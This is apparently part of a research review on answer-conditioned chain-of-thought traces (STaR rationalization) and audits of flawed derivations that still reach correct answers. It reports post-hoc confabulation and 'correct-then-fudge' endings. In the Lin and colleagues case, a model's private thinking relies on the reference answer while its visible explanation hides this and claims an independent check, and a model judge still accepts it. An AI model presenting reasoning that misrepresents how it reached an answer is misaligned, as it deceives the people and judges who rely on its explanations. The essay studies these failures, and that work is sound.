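A wrong target exposes this behaviour because a valid argument from true premises cannot have a false conclusion. The reader therefore knows before starting that any trace ending at 36 contains a false step or a gap. *Post-hoc* reasoning of this kind also appears when the wrong answer is not in the prompt. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers altered a model's internal activations to steer it towards an incorrect answer, then read the reasoning it produced. They found *confabulation*, in which the model supports the answer with false premises, and *non-entailment*, in which the conclusion does not follow from what comes before, often in the same trace.

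Errors in a trace are harder to notice when the target answer is correct. Suppose a weaker model attempts the vacuum cleaner problem already knowing that the answer is 18. It correctly works back to 12, but then takes a third of 12 instead of a third of the original stock, and adds 4 to get 16. To make up the missing 2, it writes, "She also sold 2 to the red house, so she started with 18." This counts those two vacuum cleaners twice, and the two errors cancel. A filter that checks only the final answer would keep this trace. A reader who knows that 18 is right would have little reason to suspect the last line, because it uses a number from the problem and sounds like part of the solution.

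This invented case is closer to rationalization than the real ones. Claude Sonnet 4 could solve the problems but had to reach a wrong answer, whereas the model writing the trace in STaR has just failed the problem and has to reach the right one. In both cases the model's own working leads to an answer other than the target, and the model has to get from one to the other. Billy's airport is an example from STaR.

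Ikram and colleagues had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, score 26,584 of these traces from 1 to 5 for how closely they resembled a typical seventh-grader's confusion. About 67% received a 5 and 24% received a 1. A score of 1 covered correct-then-fudge, but also broken arithmetic, invented numbers and reasoning too incoherent to count as a misconception, so the rate of fudging alone is lower than 24% if the judge was accurate. The figure also can't be assumed to hold for traces written toward correct answers, because the prompt asked for a mistake.

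The judge was not always accurate. Its instructions described correct-then-fudge and required a score of 1 for it, yet some traces that fit the description passed with a score of at least 3. In one, a driver has 90 miles left and an hour to cover them. The model correctly works out that he needs to average 90 miles per hour, then decides on 60 because he has already been driving at 60. In another, it correctly finds that a girl can make 11 bracelets, then doubles the number to 22 without explanation. Both traces had also passed a second filter, in which a small model read the trace with its ending removed and had to arrive at the same wrong answer. These flaws are easy to see for anyone who knows the correct answers, which the judge had in its prompt.

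In another test from the same paper, Ikram and colleagues showed models the opening of a flawed student solution, without the correct answer, and told them to continue it with its mistakes intact. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, ended at the correct answer in 70% of 587 cases and at the student's wrong answer in 22%. For gpt-oss-20b, at its low reasoning setting, the figures were 20% and 51%. The stronger model may have openly corrected some of the mistakes, which would make those solutions usable. Where it did not, it produced a flawed derivation with a correct answer, despite having no hint and being told to keep the mistakes. A strong model can evidently reach the right answer from a flawed opening, which makes unsound working more likely to pass a filter that checks only the final answer.

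### Lin and colleagues' test of 50 failed questions

In the test mentioned earlier, Lin and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, the correct answers to 50 questions that it had failed eight times each with its thinking mode on. GPT-5 accepted the model's explanations for over half of them. The questions came from CrossThink-QA, a data set that covers science, economics and other general subjects.

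GPT-5 received the question, the explanation and the reference answer, and judged the explanation on two criteria. *Correctness* covered whether the logic and conclusion were right and whether each step was reasonable and coherent. *Independence* covered whether the text showed obvious traces of the reference answer, such as a statement that the writer already knew it. For each criterion, GPT-5 gave a yes or no and a sentence or two of reasons.

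None of the model's 400 unaided attempts reached a correct answer, so none contained a complete, sound derivation. If the judge was right, the model wrote acceptable reasoning for at least 26 of the 50 questions when it could see the answer. In that case, the hint improved the reasoning as well as the answers, which rationalization needs if it is to work on problems the model has failed.

It also leaves up to 24 questions on which the model did not produce acceptable reasoning even when given the answer. An answer filter would keep any of those traces that ended at the reference answer, and most of them probably did, since the answer was in the prompt. The flawed share could therefore be as high as 48%, but it could also be much lower, because a trace that derives the answer properly and then mentions already knowing it would fail on independence even though its steps are sound. Lin and colleagues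 do not report the two criteria separately or give a more exact figure than "over 50%". The sample is also small enough that, if exactly 26 questions passed, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate would run from about 38% to 66%.

Lin and colleagues print one accepted trace in full, next to the model's failed attempt at the same question. The question asks which of ten renewable energy sources has the highest capacity factor, meaning the ratio of a plant's actual output to its maximum possible output. The correct answer is geothermal energy. Without it, the model chose hydroelectric. The question turns on a few figures that the model recalled from memory, and they changed once it could see the answer:

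| | Answer hidden | Answer in view |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 15–20% | 20–30% |
| Wind | 30–40% | 30–40% |
| Hydroelectric | 80–90% | 40–60% |
| Geothermal | 50–60% | 60–70% or more |

The figure for wind stayed the same and the one for solar panels rose slightly, but the two figures that decide the question changed places. Lin and colleagues consider the new estimates more accurate and present the case as evidence that the answer prompted a more careful discussion. They may be right, since knowing that the answer is geothermal could help a model recall that geothermal plants run around the clock, and the trace does include that point.

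But the model could have produced the same text by choosing numbers to fit the answer. Qwen3-1.7B writes a private thinking text before its visible response, and here that text names geothermal as the reference answer before it gives any figures. It then states that the model needs to work the problem out "without referencing the answer", and later repeats that the reference answer is geothermal, "But I need to figure out why." None of this appears in the finished explanation, which claims to verify that geothermal has the highest capacity factor but contains no check. GPT-5, which had evidently not seen the thinking text, accepted the explanation on both criteria and found "no signs of relying on" the provided answer.

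Giving the model a wrong answer would have helped to separate the two explanations. If the prompt had named tidal energy as the correct answer, a model that was using the hint to recall relevant facts should have had trouble supporting that answer, while a model that was fitting numbers to the answer would have raised its estimate for tides. Lin and colleagues did not run this comparison.

The example also shows that explanations of some factual answers contain little that a reader can check. The decisive step here is a remembered number. The explanation is sound if the number is true, but the text gives the reader no way to tell. Results from CrossThink-QA and CommonsenseQA may therefore be a poor guide to mathematics, where a writer who works backwards has to produce steps that a reader can check.

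### How far to trust the judge

Lin and colleagues do not report checking GPT-5's verdicts against human ones, and studies of other judges have mixed results. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) tested Qwen3 models as judges of other models' answers. On one set of questions, only about 36% of the answers were right. Qwen3-8B accepted 64% of the answers when it saw them alone, and 94% when it also saw the reasoning. Qwen3-32B accepted at least 90% either way. If GPT-5 is at all susceptible to the same effect, flawed but fluent reasoning towards a correct answer is the hardest case for it, because it can't catch the flaw by noticing that the answer is wrong.

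By contrast, *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) found that its model judge was stricter than people. It used GPT-6 Astra, a far newer model, to judge whether rationales about persuasive images were properly grounded, and compared its verdicts with those of a majority of human raters. They disagreed on 42 rationales, 33 of which the judge rejected and the people accepted. People accepted 238 of the 247 rationales that the judge accepted. A similarly strict judge would make the figure of "over 50%" too low.

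Neither study used GPT-5 or hinted traces, so neither shows how much to adjust the result. Of the two possible errors, leniency seems the greater worry here. The judge had the reference answer in its prompt and had to decide whether the reasoning led to it, which encourages a charitable reading. A judge accepted traces from Ikram and colleagues that had fudged endings, even though its instructions described such flaws. Lin and colleagues also instructed their writer to hide its knowledge of the answer, and they report that it mentioned the reference answer less often as they trained it.

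Even careful reading may not reveal much if a trace is well written. Peng and colleagues warn that rationalization after the fact need not make a response look worse or score lower. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise interprets answer-conditioned traces as coherent narratives that satisfy an answer filter. However, its evidence is about how early the answer appears in a trace, and a trace that states its answer in the first line can still go on to prove it.

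### Explanations that people wrote for known answers

Before STaR, people were already writing explanations for known answers, and other people were rating them. For CoS-E, a collection built on CommonsenseQA, crowdworkers wrote short explanations of why the correct option is correct. For ECQA, a later collection covering the same questions, writers also had to explain why the other options are wrong.

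Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, examined all 1,221 CoS-E rationales for one part of the data set and found that 88% contained no background knowledge that would help someone understand the answer. About half of those gave the answer away, such as "discount shop retail shop" for a question about where to find a cheap book, and the rest did not do even that. The sentence "Rivers flow trough valleys" appeared 119 times, almost always under questions unrelated to rivers.

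Sun and colleagues also wrote deliberately empty rationales for 100 questions by combining each question and its answer into a statement. They asked raters whether they would use the empty rationale or the crowdworker's to explain the answer to a child or a foreigner. For CoS-E, raters rejected both for 92% of the questions, chose the empty one for 5%, and chose the crowdworker's for 3%. For ECQA, they chose the crowdworker's 73% of the time.

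People who knew the answers wrote both collections, so what they were asked to produce can explain the difference between the collections, but their knowledge of the answers can't. Those simply asked for an explanation mostly wrote restatements, while those writing for ECQA, who had to address every option, gave reasons. Although the comparison is between human writers, and background knowledge is a different criterion from soundness, the comparison suggests that the instructions given with a known answer matter a great deal.

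Sun and colleagues also trained T5, an older language model, to write rationales in the style of each collection. T5 saw the question and the options but not which option was correct, so its texts are answer-blind. Raters compared them with the human-written ones on the same 120 questions that they had used to compare CoS-E with ECQA:

| Rationales | Shown beside | Adds background knowledge | Gives the answer away |
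|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA, human | CoS-E, human | 86% | 83% |
| ECQA, human | ECQA-style, T5 | 63% | 89% |
| CoS-E, human | ECQA, human | 30% | 43% |
| CoS-E, human | CoS-E-style, T5 | 46% | 52% |
| ECQA-style, T5 | ECQA, human | 42% | 64% |
| CoS-E-style, T5 | CoS-E, human | 38% | 41% |

Raters found background knowledge less often in the T5 texts than in the human ones. T5 and the human writers differed in far more than what they could see, so this doesn't show that seeing the answer improves an explanation.

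The human-written ECQA rationales were the same in both comparisons, but the share that raters credited with background knowledge fell from 86% to 63%. For CoS-E, also written by humans, the share rose from 30% to 46%. Raters chose which of two texts provided the knowledge, or answered "both" or "neither", so a weak rationale could score higher when paired with another weak one. They judged separately whether each text gave the answer away, and those results changed by only 6 and 8 points. Agreement between raters in the original comparison was modest, at 0.43 for background knowledge and 0.26 to 0.30 for giving the answer away, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

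### Why a preference is not an audit

The human evaluation in the STaR paper only compared rationales with one another. Zelikman and colleagues took 50 questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before STaR training, when prompted with a few examples, and afterward. They showed each of 20 crowdworkers ten of these questions. Each question came with three rationales in random order, one from the model before STaR training, one from the model after it and one from CoS-E. The workers ranked the three by how well they justified the answer.

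Raters were 30% more likely to rank the STaR rationale above the untrained model's than the reverse (p = .039), and 74% more likely to prefer it to a human-written one (p < .001). If those figures are ratios of wins to losses, raters preferred the STaR rationale in about 57% of comparisons with the untrained model's and 64% of comparisons with human-written ones.

These results are evidence that training on filtered traces written without access to the answer can improve a model's explanations, at least as judged by crowdworkers and on questions the model could already answer. They don't show the effect of rationalization, because the STaR rationales came from a model trained without that step, on questions it had answered correctly without a hint.

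The instructions told the workers that each question had one predetermined correct answer and asked how well each text justified it, so the workers did not judge whether the reasoning was sound either. They were to treat the letter at the end of a rationale as correct even if another option seemed more reasonable, and even if the letter did not match the words before it. For example, one question asks where some hikers were worried about germs, and the correct option was (c), "water". The untrained model had concluded that the answer was "filtering straw (c)". A filter that checks only the letter counts that as correct, and the workers were told to do the same.

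Someone ranking justifications for a known answer does not need to ask whether the reasoning would have led to that answer. For example, one question asked how to become a good writer, and the answer was "study literature". The untrained model gave no reason, while the STaR model wrote "Literature is a form of study." A worker could reasonably rank the STaR model's response higher because it at least attempts a reason, and it is fair to count that as a win for STaR. However, neither response supports the answer, so both derivations are flawed regardless of how they are ranked.

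The win over human writers means even less, given what Sun and colleagues found in CoS-E. One human rationale in the comparison, for a question about Pokémon cards, was a string of capitals ending in "SO FEEL REALLY RARE TO DELAY". Zelikman and colleagues knew about the problem. They avoided the newer edition of CoS-E where they could because it contained so many duplicates, and they said they were not claiming that their model explained answers as well as people do.

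As a rough check that did not depend on anyone's preference, the researchers compared the number of calculation steps in the model's solutions to the grade-school word problems with the number in the human-written solutions. The counts matched in 53% to 57% of cases. Where they differed, the model usually took fewer steps, sometimes because it skipped some and occasionally because it found another method. One solution reduced a seven-step problem to a single step by ignoring redundant information. A short trace can therefore be a flawed derivation or an elegant one, so someone has to check the steps to tell which it is.

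## Step-level audits of correct solutions written without the answer

Most step-level audits have covered answer-blind traces, which the model wrote from the problem alone. These audits supply a baseline, because an answer filter lets flawed derivations through even when the model has not seen the answer. Suppose 30% of a set of hinted traces are flawed. If only 5% of unaided correct solutions to the same problems are flawed, the hint has probably done a lot of harm, but if 30% of them are, it has made no difference.

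Published figures for this baseline range from about 1% to more than 50%. Problem difficulty explains part of this spread, but much of it comes from differences in what auditors counted as a flaw.

### From grade-school problems to olympiads

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model in several ways on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. For each version of the model, they took 200 problems it had answered correctly and asked human annotators, who could see a reference solution, to mark the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or if the solver would have to undo it before reaching the correct solution.

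One version of the model was trained in a loop that Uesato and colleagues equate with STaR. The model wrote 96 attempts at each training problem, then trained on those with correct answers. In the audit, 19.8% of this version's solutions with correct answers contained a major mistake, compared with 11.4% for a version trained on human-written solutions. The two versions had almost the same accuracy (76.5% and 77.7%), so accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference.

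One flawed solution is to a problem that asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model calculates that he uses six a day and doubles this to get 12, the correct answer, but its reason for doubling is that "there are 2 days in a day".

Some readers would forgive a slip like that, and the annotators often disagreed about whether a solution had a major mistake. For the STaR-like version, at least one of two annotators found a major mistake in 31.7% of the solutions, but both did so in only 7.9%, a quarter of the solutions that either flagged. The published 19.8% is the average of these two figures. If both annotators flagged solutions equally often, their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The version trained on human solutions had fewer mistakes by both measures (18.0%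 and 4.8%), so the ranking of the two versions is more reliable than the percentage reported for either one.

The share of correct-answer solutions that contain errors rises steeply on harder problems. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected solutions from twelve open models in the Qwen and Llama families and had annotators with doctoral-level mathematics find the earliest error in each. Among solutions with correct answers, the annotators found errors in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH (mostly high-school competition problems), 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. The GSM8K figure covers 200 solutions and the others cover 500 each. The share rose with difficulty for every model, as the flawed-share formula predicts when sound attempts become rarer.

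Zheng and colleagues defined error broadly to include wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts, and missing conditions or justifications that affect a solution's validity.

Three annotators read each solution, and if they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added up to two more until three gave the same verdict. They discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three annotators agreed. This probably lowered the measured share of flawed solutions, because annotators who considered a solution flawed also had to pick the same step for their verdicts to match. On Omni-MATH, the first three annotators were unanimous on 80% of the solutions eventually labeled sound, but on only 48% of those labeled as containing an error. Most of the solutions with an error label had wrong answers.

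### Solutions chosen from many attempts

A developer whose model fails a problem can keep sampling until it gets the right answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, studied how this affects the reasoning. They tested three general-purpose Llama models (3 to 70 billion parameters) and three Qwen2.5-Math models (1.5 to 72 billion) on 90 problems from the 2022 to 2024 AIME contests, 100 from MATH and 100 from Omni-MATH. In the main tests, the models attempted each problem up to 256 times, and a reward model (a model trained to score solutions) helped choose which attempt to submit.

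Human annotators then read the chosen solutions step by step. They counted a solution with a correct answer as a "false positive" if it had any of four kinds of fault. Wang and colleagues print an example of each:

- *Jump in reasoning.* Llama-3.1-70B answers an AIME problem about pairs of subsets under seven headings. It announces that it will count the pairs, derive a formula, simplify it and calculate a ratio, but it does none of this. It then gives the correct answer, 245.
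- *Logical error.* Qwen2.5-Math-7B has to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. It assumes that the expression equals 1 at both ends of the interval and −1 in the middle, which gives 8x² − 8x + 1 and a total of 17. It confirms that this expression meets the condition but never shows that no other expression gives a larger total.
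- *Calculation error.* The same model needs the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It calculates the sum as 3.31758 when the true value is about 3.847, but the whole-number part is 3 either way.
- *Conceptual error.* The model has to find the last digit of a tower of powers containing twenty-four 24s. It misreads the notation and uses a tower of only four. Both numbers end in 6.

Wang and colleagues chart the rates for particular models and benchmarks but give no overall figure. For Qwen2.5-Math-72B, the rate rose with benchmark difficulty. On AIME, Llama-3.1-70B had a higher rate than Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a much smaller model with specialist training, mainly because the Llama model skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

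Extra attempts produced more correct answers and more sound solutions, but correct answers still outnumbered sound solutions. The false-positive rate was especially high under pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts reaches the right answer. This fits the earlier point that extra attempts add only accidental successes on problems a model cannot solve soundly.

Wang and colleagues do not report how often their annotators agreed. They also allowed annotators to ignore minor errors that leave the answer unchanged. The cube-root slip seems to be one, yet they include it among their examples of flaws, so annotators evidently had to decide for themselves which errors to ignore.

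### Six types of flaw

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how models reach correct answers from bad reasoning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a reward that depended only on the final answer, then had it write four solutions to each of 170 questions: 30 from AIME 2024, 50 from MATH, 40 from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) and 50 from OlympiadBench.

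Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro reviewed the 680 solutions and drafted a list of flaw types. Four PhD students then checked the solutions, using web search and language models. They could label a flaw "other" if it didn't fit the list. Mang and colleagues used the students' labels to settle on six types. The examples below come from the paper's definitions and from its instructions to Gemini.

| Type | Count | Example |
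|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | 34 | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero; the solution is x = 2, so the result is still valid |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Finds a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 for both |
| Inductive overgeneralization | 21 | Sees that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and declares it even for every n |
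| Miracle steps | 21 | Solves a wrong equation to get x = −827, then writes the correct value, x = 73 |
| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true of the largest triangle, the one the question asks about |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | Finds x = −5 instead of x = 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x |

One solution can contain several types of flaw. In an example from the paper, the task is to find every pair of functions f and g that satisfies an equation for all positive integers n. The only such pair is f(n) = n and g(n) = 1. The model tries two other pairs, finds that both fail, and then substitutes the correct pair without saying where it came from, which is a miracle step. It declares this pair a solution after checking only n = 1, which is an overgeneralization. While arguing that no other pair works, it also calculates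 f(f(n)) as n² instead of n, a mistake that doesn't affect the answer.

An unexplained guess doesn't necessarily ruin a derivation. If the model had substituted the pair for a general n, it would have found n + 1 on both sides of the equation, which proves that the pair works. It would still have needed a real argument that no other pair works. The miracle step is a flaw here because no later step justifies it.

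Mang and colleagues also describe a solution that reaches the right answer by coincidence. A point has moved six times under the same three-part process (reflect in the x-axis, move up 2, reflect in the y-axis), and the model has to find where it started. The model counts each part as a whole application, so it undoes the process twice instead of six times. Two applications return any point to its original position, so undoing two gives the same point as undoing six.

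The paper does not state an overall flawed share for this model, but it can be calculated from the appendix. In a comparison of human and Gemini verdicts there, people judged 152 of the model's 403 correct-answer solutions (38%) to be flawed. The appendix also breaks the results down by benchmark, but these figures combine the model with a second one that Mang and colleagues trained with rubric rewards. People found flaws in 14% of the correct solutions on MATH, 41% on AIME, 45% on AMC and 53% on OlympiadBench. The OlympiadBench share is well above the 32% that Zheng and colleagues found on the same benchmark, but the two audits used different models and definitions.

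### The challenge set

Mang and colleagues assembled a challenge set of 32 questions to find out whether stronger models make the same mistakes. For each question, their baseline model had reached the right answer at least once in 32 attempts, but every solution that reached it was flawed. Four leading models of 2025 then each wrote one solution to each question, and human annotators checked the solutions.

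| Model | Flawed / correct answers | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 / 29 | 14% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 8 / 27 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 / 26 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 12 / 25 | 48% |

Mang and colleagues chose questions on which flawed reasoning could lead to the right answer and the baseline model never produced a sound derivation, so the four models' shares would probably be lower on ordinary competition questions. The samples are also small, so the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 runs from about 5% to 31%.

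Even so, these questions misled stronger models too. One question places two rectangles so that four of their corners, D, E, C and F, lie on one line, and asks for the length of CE. All four models considered only one of the possible orders of these corners. On a question about a large triangular array of numbers, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 worked out enough rows to see a last digit repeat and then claimed, without proof, that the pattern was periodic.

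o4-mini tended to write very short solutions, and the annotators sometimes found its reasoning hard to assess. Mang and colleagues say that this may have raised its rate. If a model works out a step privately and leaves it out, an auditor who counts gaps will record a flaw in the text even if the hidden reasoning was sound.

### Can a remembered answer act as a hint?

In a miracle step, the correct answer appears with no derivation. Mang and colleagues tested whether their model could produce the answer without any written reasoning. They made it output only a final answer and collected its top 64 candidates using beam search, which keeps track of the most probable outputs.

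The correct answer was among the 64 for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was among them for 83% of problems where the model had written a miracle step and 63% of problems with other types of flaw. Mang and colleagues suggest that the model had seen many of the questions and answers during pretraining and could jump to a remembered answer when a derivation was failing.

If they are right, a memorized answer works like a hint even when the prompt contains only the problem. Some flawed derivations in the baseline would then have the same cause as those in rationalized traces, so comparing the two would understate the effect of having the answer.

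Random guessing can't explain the result. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. OlympiadBench answers can be formulas, equations or sets of numbers, yet the model found them about as often as AIME answers. Mang and colleagues also doubt that the problems were easy, because the model solved fewer than 20% of the competition-level ones in a single attempt even when it could reason in writing.

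It is harder to rule out that the model used clues in the problem to narrow down the answers. Mang and colleagues argue against this, partly on the grounds that the candidates covered wide ranges that differed from problem to problem, but the candidates they print look a lot like educated guesses. For a geometry problem whose answer is 468, 12 of the 13 candidates they print are multiples of 13, the radius of a circle in the problem. Only 76 positive multiples of 13 are below 1,000, so a model that guessed only multiples of the radius could cover most of them with 64 candidates.

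The list for another problem, about numbers up to 2024, looks similar. It includes 1012, 506 and 1518, which are a half, a quarter and three quarters of 2024. The correct answer, 809, is close to two fifths of 2024. A model could produce both lists by partly working through the problems, without having seen the answers.

Memorization and educated guessing would affect training data differently. A model that has memorized an answer can write it even when the derivation is flawed, just as it could with a hint, so nearly all its flawed traces on that problem would pass the filter. If the model is instead guessing among 64 plausible candidates, most of its jumps to an answer would be wrong, and the filter would remove them. A memorized answer should usually rank at or near the top of the candidate list, so finding it somewhere in the top 64 is weak evidence of memorization.

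The gap between 83% and 63% is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the higher figure covers only the 21 miracle steps the annotators counted, the gap would disappear if about four of them had turned out differently. A comparison with problems the model solved soundly would also help, because the model may be able to produce those answers directly just as easily. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the link with memorization is only a correlation. Changing the numbers in each problem would be a better test, because a memorized answer would then be wrong but the clues would still work.

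*The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) gives further evidence that models settle on answers before they finish writing. It reports that researchers could often recover a model's answer from an early part of its trace on MATH, and that the model committed to an answer later on a harder benchmark. But the early part already contains some working, so this doesn't show that the model remembered the answer either.

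### False steps in physics solutions from 2026

The most recent audit covers much stronger models and finds far fewer serious flaws. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 physics problems in numbered steps. The problems came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions at the limit of what current models can answer. To make guessing harder, the researchers left out multiple-choice questions and kept only problems that needed several steps of reasoning.

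They judged the final answer separately from the reasoning and recorded the earliest step containing a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the trace's own earlier reasoning. Physicists annotated 174 of the 237 solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 labelled all of them through a structured debate, so GPT-5.5 helped judge its own work. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side proposed which label.

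Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 contained a false step, or 16%. Yeadon and colleagues sorted these by the part that the error played in the solution:

- Eight errors were in lines of reasoning that the model abandoned or explicitly corrected.
- Seven were in additional claims that the solution didn't need.
- Seven were numerical or algebraic mistakes that left the requested result unchanged.
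- Two were failures in the main argument for the answer.

One of the two failures was on a question about whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases, which is the wrong quantity. The answer was still right because the mute's added mass lowers the frequency. The other question was how many values in a physical spectrum lie below 14. The model wrote that two of the values were exactly equal, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85. Its count was still correct because both are below 14.

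If only these two solutions count as flawed, the share falls from 16% to 1.3%. In the other 22 solutions, a reader could delete or correct the false step and keep the rest of the argument.

The audit also gives a rough estimate of how often unsound reasoning reaches the right answer when the model has no hint. Of the 107 solutions with a false step, 24 (22%) had the right answer. If only the two failed arguments and the 83 solutions with wrong answers count as unsound, the figure is about 2%. The corresponding estimates from the AIME test by Shen and colleagues, whose writer could see a reference solution, were 94% and 97%. The models, problems and definitions differ, but these differences are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

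During preparation, Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 physics questions closely and judged the supplied reference answers to 16 of them incorrect or physically defective. They corrected the answers to the questions they kept. A filter that used the original answers would have rejected some sound solutions and kept flawed ones that happened to match.

### How definitions and auditors change the rate

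The percentages in the table cannot be ranked against one another because the audits used different models, problems and definitions of a flawed derivation.

| Audit | Writers | Problems and correct-answer solutions | Auditors | What counts as a flaw | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | 70B model, STaR-like training | GSM8K, 200 | Two human annotators per solution | Major mistake in a step | 19.8% (7.9% if both must agree, 31.7% if one is enough) |
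| Uesato and colleagues | Same model, trained on human solutions | GSM8K, 200 | Two human annotators per solution | Major mistake in a step | 11.4% (4.8% to 18.0%) |
| Zheng and colleagues | 12 Qwen and Llama models | GSM8K, 200; MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, 500 each | Three to five experts per solution | Any error, including missing justification | 3.5%; 18.8%, 32.2% and 51.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Math models | MATH, AIME and Omni-MATH; number varies by test | Human annotators | Errors and jumps; minor errors optional | Charts only; higher on harder problems |
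| Mang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B trained on final answers | AIME, MATH, AMC and OlympiadBench, 403 | Four annotators | Six types, including unproved claims | 38% |
| Mang and colleagues, challenge set | Four leading models of 2025 | 32 specially chosen questions, 25 to 29 per model | Human annotators | Six types, including unproved claims | 14% to 48% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Three leading models of 2026 | 79 physics questions, 154 | Physicists and two models, with an adjudicator | A false step; omitted derivations don't count | 16% (1.3% for failed arguments only) |

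The same trace can be flawed in one audit and acceptable in another:

| What the trace does before reaching the right answer | Wang and colleagues | Mang and colleagues | Yeadon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces a plan but derives nothing | Flawed | Flawed | Not flawed |
| Divides by x without checking that x is not zero | Annotator decides | Flawed | Not flawed |
| Miscalculates a number that doesn't affect the answer | Annotator decides | Flawed | Flawed |
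| Makes a false claim and then corrects it | Annotator decides | Not flawed | Flawed |

The first row describes the Llama solution that ended in 245. It perhaps contains less reasoning than any other trace in these audits, but it would pass under Yeadon and colleagues' definition because it contains no false statements. Their definition suits a study of false claims but would be a poor way to audit training data, because a model can learn little from a trace that has no derivation.

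Of the 131 flaws that Mang and colleagues recorded, 55 are neglected preconditions or overgeneralizations, and most of these would not count as false steps. Some of the 18 unverified assumptions might not either. A rule that ignored missing justification could therefore remove around half of the recorded flaws. The share of solutions counted as flawed would fall by less if many of the affected solutions also contained a false step.

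The choice of definition also affects comparisons with hinted traces. In Shen and colleagues' test, about a quarter of the correct answers depended on a result that the model had borrowed from the reference solution and never justified. That figure isn't comparable with Yeadon and colleagues' 16%, because their definition excludes missing justification, the only flaw Shen and colleagues counted. Miracle steps are a closer match, since they also introduce a result without justification. Mang and colleagues counted 21, or about 5% of their model's 403 correct solutions. The two groups used different versions of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and both included AIME 2024. The difference between 5% and 25% is therefore suggestive, but Mang and colleagues' set also included many easier problems, and they used human annotators, whereas Shen and colleagues used a model.

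Auditors agree more often on whether a solution contains an error than on where the error is. In a pilot for the physics audit, pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on the final answer 93% of the time and on the presence of an error 86%, but they named the same step only 43% of the time. The largest source of disagreement in their discussion was exploratory reasoning, in which a model tries something and gives it up. In the main audit, the physicists and the two models agreed 79% of the time on whether a solution that both had labelled contained an error. The final label depended on the lead author's decision for 16 of the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers.

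The share of solutions judged flawed is especially sensitive to such disagreements when it is low. If auditors wrongly flag 5% of sound solutions, they will report a share of about 5% for a data set with no flaws. Requiring two auditors to agree removes many false alarms but also discards real flaws that only one of them noticed.

### How reliable are model judges?

Expert annotation is slow and expensive, so larger audits use language models as judges. In 2024, most models did this poorly. Zheng and colleagues gave judges the problem and the solution and asked for the earliest error. They scored each judge on the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, which is low if either accuracy is low. GPT-4o scored 61.9 out of 100, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 87.9. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and two open models as judges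 on 453 solutions and found none of the three models satisfactory.

Mang and colleagues report better results for Gemini-2.5-Pro, which they gave the correct answer and a description of the six types of flaw. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 88% of 859 solutions with correct answers. Its precision was 98% and its recall was 83%, and they conclude that it makes "very few spurious accusations".

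Their own data contradict this. The two percentages measure how well Gemini identified sound solutions. Gemini caught 295 of the 304 solutions that people had flagged as flawed (97%), but people considered 93 of the 388 solutions it flagged (24%) to be sound. On MATH, they considered 50 of the 94 it flagged to be sound. Based on Gemini's verdicts, the flawed share on MATH would be 30%, more than twice the 14% that people found. For the model trained only on final answers, the flawed share across all four benchmarks would be 46% instead of 38%.

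Yeadon and colleagues tested eight judges on their physics solutions and found that seeing the reference answer helped the judges notice wrong answers but not mistakes in solutions with correct answers. Without the reference answer, the judges flagged an average of 52% of the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers. When the prompt included the reference answer and described it as correct, they flagged 44%, although a difference of that size could be due to chance. The proportion of wrong-answer solutions they flagged rose by 30 percentage points when they had the reference answer.

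The two results are less contradictory than they seem. Mang and colleagues told Gemini to look for "imprecise points" as well as errors and listed examples of each, which encourages a judge to find fault. Yeadon and colleagues asked their judges to look only for false claims, and the physics was hard even for specialists. They did warn the judges that a solution could reach the correct answer and still contain a false step.

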